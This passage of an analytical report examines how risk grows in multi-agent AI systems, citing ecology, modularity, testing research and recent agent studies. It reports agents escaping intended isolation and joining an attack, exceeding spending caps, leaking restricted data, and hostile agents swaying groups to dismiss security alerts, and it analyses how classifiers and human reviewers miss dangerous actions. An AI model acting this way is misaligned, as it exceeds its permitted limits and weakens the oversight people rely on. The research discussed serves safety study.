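In 1972 Robert May asked a related question about ecosystems: does a system with many interacting species return to normal after a small disturbance? Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate his answer and extend it. Suppose that each of n species affects any other with probability C. The effects vary randomly around zero, with a typical strength σ (their standard deviation), and each species left alone recovers from a disturbance at a rate d. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if:

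σ√(nC) < d

The system is almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than d. For example, if C is 10%, σ is 0.5 and d is 1, the condition fails once there are 41 species. Each species is stable on its own, so the instability comes entirely from their interactions.

This result depends heavily on the interactions being random. Allesina and Tang kept the same typical strength and number of interactions but gave the species in each pair opposite effects on each other, as when prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. The condition then first failed at 303 species. When the two effects in each pair had the same sign, so that they reinforced a disturbance, it first failed at 15.

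Engineers can build opposing effects into a system. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by turning the heating down as the room warms up. In the flash crash, by contrast, selling and trading volume drove each other up.

Designers can also limit how many connections each component has. If every component interacts with about k others regardless of the system's size, then C is about k/n and the condition becomes σ√k < d, which doesn't depend on the number of components. May's limit therefore constrains growth in systems where each new component can affect a fixed share of all the others, because each component's connections increase as the system grows.

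Structure does not always make a system more stable, though. In Allesina and Tang's simulations with the same settings, the largest predator–prey system that was stable at least half the time had 314 species when the pairs were arranged at random, but only 149 when they were arranged in a realistic food web. Stability in May's sense is also narrower than safety, because it concerns small disturbances around a steady state, while a single deletion made DynamoDB unreachable.

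### Fewer connections

Limiting how many others each component interacts with greatly reduces the number of pairs that could cause harm. If each of 1,000 components interacts with only six others, there are 3,000 interacting pairs instead of 499,500. If each pair has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm on a given day, the daily risk falls from 99.3% to about 3%. With the limit of six in place, doubling the number of components only doubles the number of pairs.

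Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the advantage of building in modules with a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts and often stops to answer the telephone. One builds each watch as a single piece, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker completes about 44 watches in a million attempts and takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as the second.

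A system's components can be connected in the same way. The second watchmaker makes 111 assemblies per watch, each from ten pieces. If components interact only within their assemblies, and each finished assembly acts as a single piece in the next, there are 111 × 45, or 4,995, interacting pairs. That is 1% of the pairs in the fully connected system, and the daily risk of a harmful pair falls to 4.9%.

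Real modules usually affect one another a little. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions between its modules are weak but not negligible. He imagines a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but take days across the building. For a while, someone can understand one room without knowing much about the others. A reviewer of a modular system has the same advantage, and also has some time to stop a problem before it reaches the next module.

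Simon also noted an exception. Most industries in an economy interact strongly with only a few others, but consumers are linked to nearly all of them. In software, a shared database can be linked to many services in the same way. When DynamoDB became unreachable, largely unrelated services failed together. Module boundaries therefore offer limited protection when all the modules depend on the same thing.

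### Few conditions trigger most software failures

Studies of software faults are another reason to doubt that every possible combination matters. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. For example, a microwave oven failure that occurs only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes requires two conditions.

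Three researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and NASA examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have exposed 97% of the flaws. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. No failure they reviewed needed more than six conditions to trigger it.

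This makes testing much more practical. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. It has 10^20 possible settings, too many to test. There are more than 48 million ways to set any four of the inputs, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so about 20,000 tests may be enough to cover them all. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number of combinations grows much faster.

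The conditions in these studies are inputs and settings, however, not separate components. An agent's inputs are often free text, which testers cannot reduce to ten values without guessing which differences matter. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Both the loss of Mars Polar Lander and the AWS outage depended on that order.

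The low numbers may partly reflect which failures investigators could explain. Only 109 of the reports on 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices had enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures are probably harder to document. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which summarises six studies, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* later provided stronger support, reporting the same maximum of six for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. However, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that combinatorial testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

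### When components fail together

Backups and checks are useful only if they don't all fail at once, so it is risky to assume that they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for one shared reason, such as the same design flaw or a faulty update. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can defeat redundancy, and that the nuclear industry led the way in studying them.

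The simplest way to estimate this risk is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed share of each component's failures, called the beta factor, to a common cause. This beta is unrelated to the β in the model of spreading errors. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, part of a manual for reliability software, explains that in the beta-factor model, either a component fails alone or the whole group fails together.

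Suppose a dangerous action must get past three automated checks, each with a miss rate of 1%. If their misses are independent, all three miss one dangerous action in a million. Now suppose the beta factor is 10%, meaning that 10% of each check's misses have a cause that makes all three miss. About one dangerous action in 1,000 then gets through, a thousand times as many as with independent misses. The chance that all three miss for separate reasons is negligible by comparison.

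Adding a fourth check of the same kind would make almost no difference, while halving the beta factor would halve the number of dangerous actions that get through. Making the checks different from one another is therefore better than adding similar ones. A human reviewer can provide that difference, but less of it if they rely on the same incomplete log as the automated checks.

In a large system, common causes also concentrate faults on rare days. Suppose each of 1,000 components has a 0.1% daily chance of a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. With a beta factor of 10%, that chance falls to 59%, but all 1,000 components fail on the same day about once every 27 years. The average is still one fault a day, but a team of reviewers that could comfortably handle the average would be overwhelmed on the day every component failed.

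The beta-factor model is crude because real common causes often affect only some of the components in a group. PTC also describes an alpha model, which gives separate probabilities to exactly two components failing, exactly three, and so on. In both models, the calculated risk depends mostly on how often components fail together, which is hard to estimate before it has happened a few times.

### Interaction strength and correction

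Risk depends less on the number of components than on how strongly they affect one another relative to how quickly the system corrects errors. Both mathematical models compare these two quantities. An error spreads when βρ(A) > δ, and a random system becomes unstable when σ√(nC) > d. Adding components increases the risk in either model only if it increases the left-hand side, which it need not do if each component has a few weak connections.

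This comparison is more useful to designers than a count of components because they can change both sides of it. They can remove connections, have components check messages before relying on them, or correct errors faster. They also need to look separately for common causes of failure, since components that never exchange messages can still fail together.

A company can make its system much riskier without adding any components. Suppose the system has 1,000 components in modules of ten, as in Simon's watch, and the company gives them a notes file that they can all read and edit. Every component can now affect every other, so the number of interacting pairs rises from 4,995 to 499,500. If each pair is as likely to cause harm as before, the daily risk rises from 4.9% to 99.3%.

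## What tests on groups of AI agents show

The formulas for harmful pairs and spreading errors depend on how strongly components affect one another, which has to be measured. Since late 2025, researchers have tested groups of AI agents on set tasks while varying how many agents there are, which of them can communicate, or how many are hostile. Nearly all of these tests are simulations, and most count wrong answers or broken rules rather than actual harm.

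### Error amplification and central coordination

The most widely quoted figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They compared single agents with small teams, giving both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The teams had four topologies:

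- Independent agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents can also send some messages directly.

The paper, as revised in April 2026, defines two "error amplification" factors. The task-level factor is the share of tasks that a team fails divided by the share that a single agent fails, and the researchers put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, but this does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The researchers estimate this factor from the text that agents produce while working, and describe it as the extra work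 that coordination failures cause.

The average success rates in the paper show how far apart the two factors are:

| Topology | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

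A team that failed every task would have a task-level factor of 1.87, far below 17, because single agents already failed more than half the tasks.

The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest value, 17.2, yet they exchange no messages, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of total work. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the factor had no significant effect on success.

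Coordination reduced some errors. In teams whose agents checked one another's work, the rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower than for single agents, while in independent teams it was 4.6% higher. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where answers are numerical and easy to check. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of facts they had already established, losing them at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Hybrid teams had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

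Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and no type of team managed more than 34.6%. The teams divided work that one agent could do in three steps, then used much of their budget on messages. Across all the tasks, using a team made almost no difference on average.

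### Larger teams on the same budget

Kim and colleagues also tested two Google models in teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Because the total budget was fixed, each added agent left less for the others. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a company paid for more computing time as it added agents.

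The researchers fitted a curve to the total number of turns, T, that a team of n agents took:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

According to this curve, doubling a team from five agents to ten roughly triples the number of turns. This makes the work harder to audit, because the record grows faster than the team. But the curve mixes the effects of team size and topology. Among teams of three, independent teams took 11.4 turns on average and decentralised teams took 26.1.

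### Conformity in groups of 50

Agents can also go wrong by following the majority. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, a random agent saw the opinions of all the others and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

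They measured the majority as m, the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. In almost all cases, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed this formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The group settles when agents' responses to the majority, m, produce the same majority, so m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. A bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as a 60–40 majority for that opinion.

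If β is no greater than 1, this equation has only one solution, and the group ends up on the side that the model prefers. If β is greater than 1, the group can also get stuck on the other side, provided that the bias is smaller than:

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For example, when β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. A group can then get stuck on the other opinion only if an agent facing an even split would choose the preferred one less than about 74% of the time. When β is 3, that figure rises to 93%, so strong conformity can trap a group on an opinion that nearly every agent would reject if the others were evenly split.

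For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition. When its groups started evenly split on a question about gender, they always moved to the same answer, but when 90% of agents started with the other answer, almost every group kept that answer. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, instead returned to their preferred answer on the same question, as did Gemma groups on a question about energy.

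The researchers call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group can be misaligned in this sense without doing harm, since many of the opinions concern political questions that people disagree on. The finding still matters for safety because it shows that testing one agent, or even one group from one starting point, can miss a stable outcome.

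Hostile agents can push a group into that outcome. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. The added agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, although the researchers describe the numbers needed for such an attack as small. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

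### Forecasting an attack on alert triage

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave groups of 12 AI agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a security alert that each agent could escalate to a person or dismiss. This choice determines whether a human reviewer sees the problem at all. Agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters, including their partners' choices. The instructions offered 100 points for matching a partner and took away 50 for differing, so the test's design produced much of the conformity.

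Tests on single agents poorly predicted how groups behaved. Two alerts differed only in whether one minor log record was missing. A single agent dismissed the first about 39% of the time and the second about 34%. In groups whose agents could not see one another's reasons, the second alert was dismissed more often than the first, by 28 percentage points.

The researchers then tried to predict what would happen if some agents always dismissed the alert. They first watched groups without hostile agents and recorded g(d), the average chance that an agent dismissed the alert when d of its five remembered partners had done so. If k of the N agents are hostile and the rest dismiss at rate m, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is approximately:

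φ = [(N − k)m + k]/N

The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself when agents respond to that evidence:

m = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5 − d) g(d)

The sum runs from d = 0 to d = 5, and C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five memories. For groups of 12 with two, four or five hostile agents, the forecasts were within one percentage point of the observed dismissal rates, which ranged from 61% to 68%.

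The researchers used the values of g(d) from groups of 12 to forecast results for groups of 24 and 48. All the forecasts were within five percentage points of the results, the margin that the researchers had set in advance. They acknowledge that this standard is easy to meet, because a constant guess of 65% also passed. The forecasts were usually a little too high, and in 8 of 12 comparisons the observed rate fell below the narrower range that the model predicted.

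These results suggest that the share of hostile agents matters more here than the size of the group. Doubling the group to 24 without adding hostile agents changed the dismissal rate for the two similar alerts by at most one percentage point. The result may not carry over to other models. The researchers could not test the forecast properly on three other model families because those models gave nearly the same answer whatever their peers did.

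Unlike the group of 50 that stayed on the wrong side, the triage groups moved back towards their original dismissal rate after the hostile agents left. This difference is consistent with weaker conformity. A group can have two stable states only if a small change in the majority can produce a larger change in how agents choose. In the triage groups, the fitted response was at most 0.904 times the change in the majority, so the hostile agents' influence should fade. But the uncertainty range for this value extends above 1, so two stable states can't be ruled out.

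Showing agents one another's reasons had mixed effects. In a test with three hostile agents and one of the two alerts, it eliminated the 21-percentage-point rise in dismissals that the attack otherwise caused. In a later test with six hostile agents and the other alert, it again weakened the attack, but it also made agents dismiss the alert more often when there was no attack. As a result, groups that could see the reasons reached a sustained 75% dismissal rate sooner than groups that could not.

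### How many harmful agents a large group can withstand

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied group size much more widely, from 100 to 2,000 agents. The agents exchanged messages and traded in a simulated market for 30 days, while some ran a pump-and-dump scheme, in which traders talk up an asset to sell it at a higher price. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and, on the same day, either prices became badly distorted or the market nearly ran out of willing traders.

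For each group size N, the researchers estimated the share of harmful agents at which half the runs collapsed. This share fell from 4.7% with 100 agents to 2.2% with 2,000, but the number of harmful agents rose from about 5 to 44. In the fitted curve, the share is proportional to N^−0.222 and the number to N^0.778, so doubling the group lowers the share by about 14% and raises the number by about 71%.

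Whether a larger group is safer depends on how harmful agents get into it. If an attacker can plant only a fixed number, such as five, they do less damage in a larger group. Below the point of collapse, doubling the group while keeping the number of harmful agents fixed cut the severity of the disruption almost in half. But if a fixed share of agents is harmful, perhaps because each has the same chance of being compromised, a larger group is more dangerous. With 3% harmful agents, a market of 100 agents would survive more often than not, while a market of 2,000 would probably collapse.

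Doubling the average number of connections per agent clearly lowered the share needed for collapse, by an average of 1.7 percentage points across groups of 300 and 1,000. Making agents follow others more closely barely changed that share. This is consistent with the finding that conformity can trap a group, because every agent in those groups of 50 could already see every other.

These results are better evidence about the rules of the simulated market than about language models, which controlled only a small minority of the traders. When the researchers used fixed rules to control those traders too, the share of harmful agents needed for collapse still fell, from 4.75% with 100 agents to 3% with 1,000. The threshold also depended heavily on the type of manipulation. It was below 1% for one scheme and between 10% and 15% for another, while a third caused no collapse even with 12% harmful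 agents.

Limiting connections between agents helps only if the limits hold. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported these figures in August. The incident is good evidence that agents' actual connections may differ from the planned ones, but a single incident cannot show how risk changes with the number of agents.

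### Shared limits and similar models

A group of agents can exceed a shared limit even if none of them is hostile. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents in small groups repeatedly decided whether to request a resource with limited capacity. They could not communicate, but they knew the capacity and how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. With four agents and enough capacity for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

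The models are old: the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones included GPT-3.5. The researchers also warn that the runs differed in other ways, such as the personalities that agents were told to adopt. In groups of three with capacity for one, agents told to be cautious caused an overload in 25% of rounds, while those told to be optimistic caused one in 89%.

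The optimistic agents may have overloaded the resource simply because they all asked for it too often. The researchers suspect that agents overload it because they reason alike and act together, which would be a common-cause failure, but the optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round.

The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the four-agent runs with larger models, an overload requires at least three agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the researchers placed 19 of the 20 agents from those runs in a category whose members contributed to an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average.

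Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, provide better evidence about newer models. They built five simulated company workflows and ran them with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one workflow, five service agents could each compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company capped the total. Each payment could be within its own limit while the total exceeded the cap, as with the £9,000 payments that never reach a reviewer. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when the researchers increased the pressure on them to perform.

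There is little evidence yet that mixing different models keeps agents from making similar mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the main failure in four of the five workflows occurred with all ten models, although at very different rates. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. These team tests measured success, so they don't show whether agents in mixed teams are less likely to make the same dangerous mistake at the same time.

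### Handoffs and approvals in company workflows

The other workflows in EAIR test what happens when agents pass information along or check one another's work. All the checks are automated, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

In a test of a sales workflow, a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. As agents summarised the discussion and updated the customer record, they could lose the distinction between the manager's support and the company's approval. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Mistakes most often entered through the status field in the customer record, where agents had to reduce a qualified statement to a single label. Later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which wrong information appeared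 during a handoff and missed the other 36 (37.5%).

Limits on what a user may see could also be lost when one agent passed the user's request to another. In another workflow, an agent asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of a user. The specialist could check what the user was entitled to see, but it did not do so in any of the 90 runs. It disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the first agent passed this information on to the user in 70 of those cases.

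Authority also affected how agents checked claims. In one test, an agent had to investigate an incident after someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agent repeated the false accusation in 1.7% of runs when the accuser was an intern, and in 20% when the accuser was a vice-president with power over the agent. It also opened fewer records when the accuser was the vice-president. A follow-up test of 48 runs suggested that power over the agent mattered more than the title, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

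Errors did not always carry through to the end. In a contract workflow, 149 of 240 runs sent the document away from the agent with access to the relevant company policy, but only six runs completed the full chain of failures the researchers were tracking, which ended in final approval. Counting every mistake would therefore overstate the harm, while counting only bad final results would miss weak points that later steps happened to compensate for.

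The researchers designed these workflows to make particular failures possible, so the rates don't estimate how often those failures happen in real companies. The tests are more useful for showing where a workflow needs a different rule. The researchers then had AI agents diagnose and repair the five workflows, for example by passing the user's permissions along with the request. After the repairs, the original failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs with one model setup. But new audits of those runs produced 30 other findings, 28 of which were related risks or ordinary operating failures.

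### No general scaling law

None of these studies supports a general rule for predicting risk from the number of agents alone. Kim and colleagues come closest to a general model, but theirs predicts task success, not harm. It accounts for 37% of the variation in results held back for testing. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little to its accuracy.

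In the full model, the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. The best-supported finding was that using a team helps less when a single agent already does well, and the gains disappear once the single agent's success rate reaches around 45%. The model correctly predicted the best topology in 87% of the cases held back for testing. That could help someone design a team for a familiar kind of task, but the researchers found it much harder to predict success rates on a type of task they had left out.

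Zhang and colleagues find a regular relationship between group size and the number of harmful agents needed for collapse, but their main estimate covers six group sizes and one form of manipulation. The formula from De Marzo and colleagues fits many models and questions, but it describes majorities as shares of a group, and researchers must remeasure conformity and bias for each combination of model and question.

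The forecasts by Magistrali and Shani suggest it is more practical to measure how agents respond to one another in a small group and then predict what a larger one will do. So far this has worked only for one small model, with the same task, rules and pattern of connections at every group size. A company that adds agents usually also changes some of these, for example by giving the new agents different jobs or access to shared files, so it would have to repeat the measurements.

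## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous action

Agents miss some errors when they check one another's work. In the company workflows that Ma and colleagues simulated, later steps missed more than a third of the wrong information that appeared during handoffs. Many companies put a person at the end of the chain and assume they will catch what the automated components missed.

To stop a dangerous action, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the action does, predict its consequences and refuse it before it runs. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder of temporary files but names the wrong folder. A hurried reviewer may not notice the mistake. A reviewer who does notice may not know what the folder contains or that another agent is reading from it. Even a reviewer who works all this out may do so only after approving the deletion.

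A reviewer can be good at every step and still miss many dangerous actions. If they succeed 90% of the time at each step they reach, they complete all four steps only 66% of the time (0.9^4) and miss 34% of dangerous actions.

### Fading attention and skill

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators in British military aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He later tested people's attention with the clock test, which lasted more than two hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarizes earlier research showing that the decline in attention typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of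 a task, with half of it in the first 15.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two possible reasons for this decline. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its simplest form, each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, and these impressions vary along a bell curve. The curve for dangerous actions is centred higher than the curve for safe ones, and the reviewer stops any action whose impression exceeds some threshold. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

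d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A reviewer who misses 25% of dangerous actions and stops 5% of safe ones has a sensitivity of about 2.3. If that reviewer becomes more reluctant to interrupt the work and stops only 1% of safe actions, they will miss 50% of dangerous ones, even though their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

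An organisation needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to work out why reviewers are missing dangerous actions. If misses rise while false alarms fall, reviewers may have become reluctant to reject actions, perhaps because colleagues complain about delays. If false alarms hold steady or rise too, the reviewers probably need rest or better information.

These findings apply most directly to people who watch automated work and can stop it. An approval prompt at least interrupts reviewers and requires a decision, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to decide well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on earlier research and industrial practice, mainly in process plants, to explain how automation takes that knowledge away. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how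 to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

Operators lose the skills they no longer use, and they lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in suddenly doesn't get that time, and neither does a developer who turns from other work to answer an agent's prompt.

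Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, since it is then unclear what the person should judge the decisions against.

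Making people record what they see does not ensure that they think about it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form that makes reviewers confirm they have read a command has the same weakness.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Most actions that reach a reviewer are safe, which makes the dangerous ones harder to catch. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target were much more likely to miss it when it was rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the same effect occurs among trained radiologists and US airport security officers.

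Untrained people can miss a target 40% of the time or more when it appears in no more than 10% of searches, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures are at the high end and come from particular studies, and some targets are hard to see even when they are common.

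Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) come closer to isolating the effect of rarity in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as one set, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than the six radiologists did in the test. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though a test session also differs from a working day in other ways.

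People seem to miss rare targets largely because they stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. Someone reading an approval prompt may likewise recognise a familiar command and stop before reading the name of the folder it will delete.

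Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback on their answers. These bursts also increased false alarms, so people may have become more willing to report a target without becoming better at recognising one.

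Reid and colleagues advise measuring reviewers' miss rate by planting known bad actions. Planting many of them may make reviewers more alert than usual, which would lead a company to underestimate how much they normally miss. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their test cases slowly, but it took them nine months to collect 100 results.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of approval prompts. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, or use "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether to block the command.

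Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

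The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
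| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the check missed 11.0%. If a company had used both, and either could stop a command, 110 dangerous commands would still have run. That is only slightly fewer than the 116 missed by the check alone, but far fewer than the 910 missed by the testers alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this kind of decline, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, "approval fatigue". But each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster and may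 be more likely to reach 50, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

The study probably overstates how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work. The code was unfamiliar, and the testers had nothing to lose if a command damaged it. They may also have assumed that nobody would let them do real harm in a test environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

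Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The test would have favoured the check if the planted commands were of the kinds the classifier had been designed to block. More importantly, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% does not show how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. Without the testers' false alarm rate, readers also cannot tell whether late refusals fell because testers could no longer recognise danger or because they had become less willing to refuse.

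Even if developers working on their own projects refused four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

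Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Another safeguard would be useful because the check missed 116 dangerous commands, but the testers caught only six of them. The advice makes sense only if people do much better when the requests are few and plainly important, which this experiment did not test.

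### Defects that pass the tests

The planted commands were obviously dangerous, but many real problems are harder to see and take active checking to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills who each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

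Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in every case:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
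| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the defect | 28 |

General checks were not enough. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested for a specific error.

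A reviewer who only has to approve or refuse doesn't need to repair the code. Participants caught 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%, if we include the four people who recognised a defect but did not fix it.

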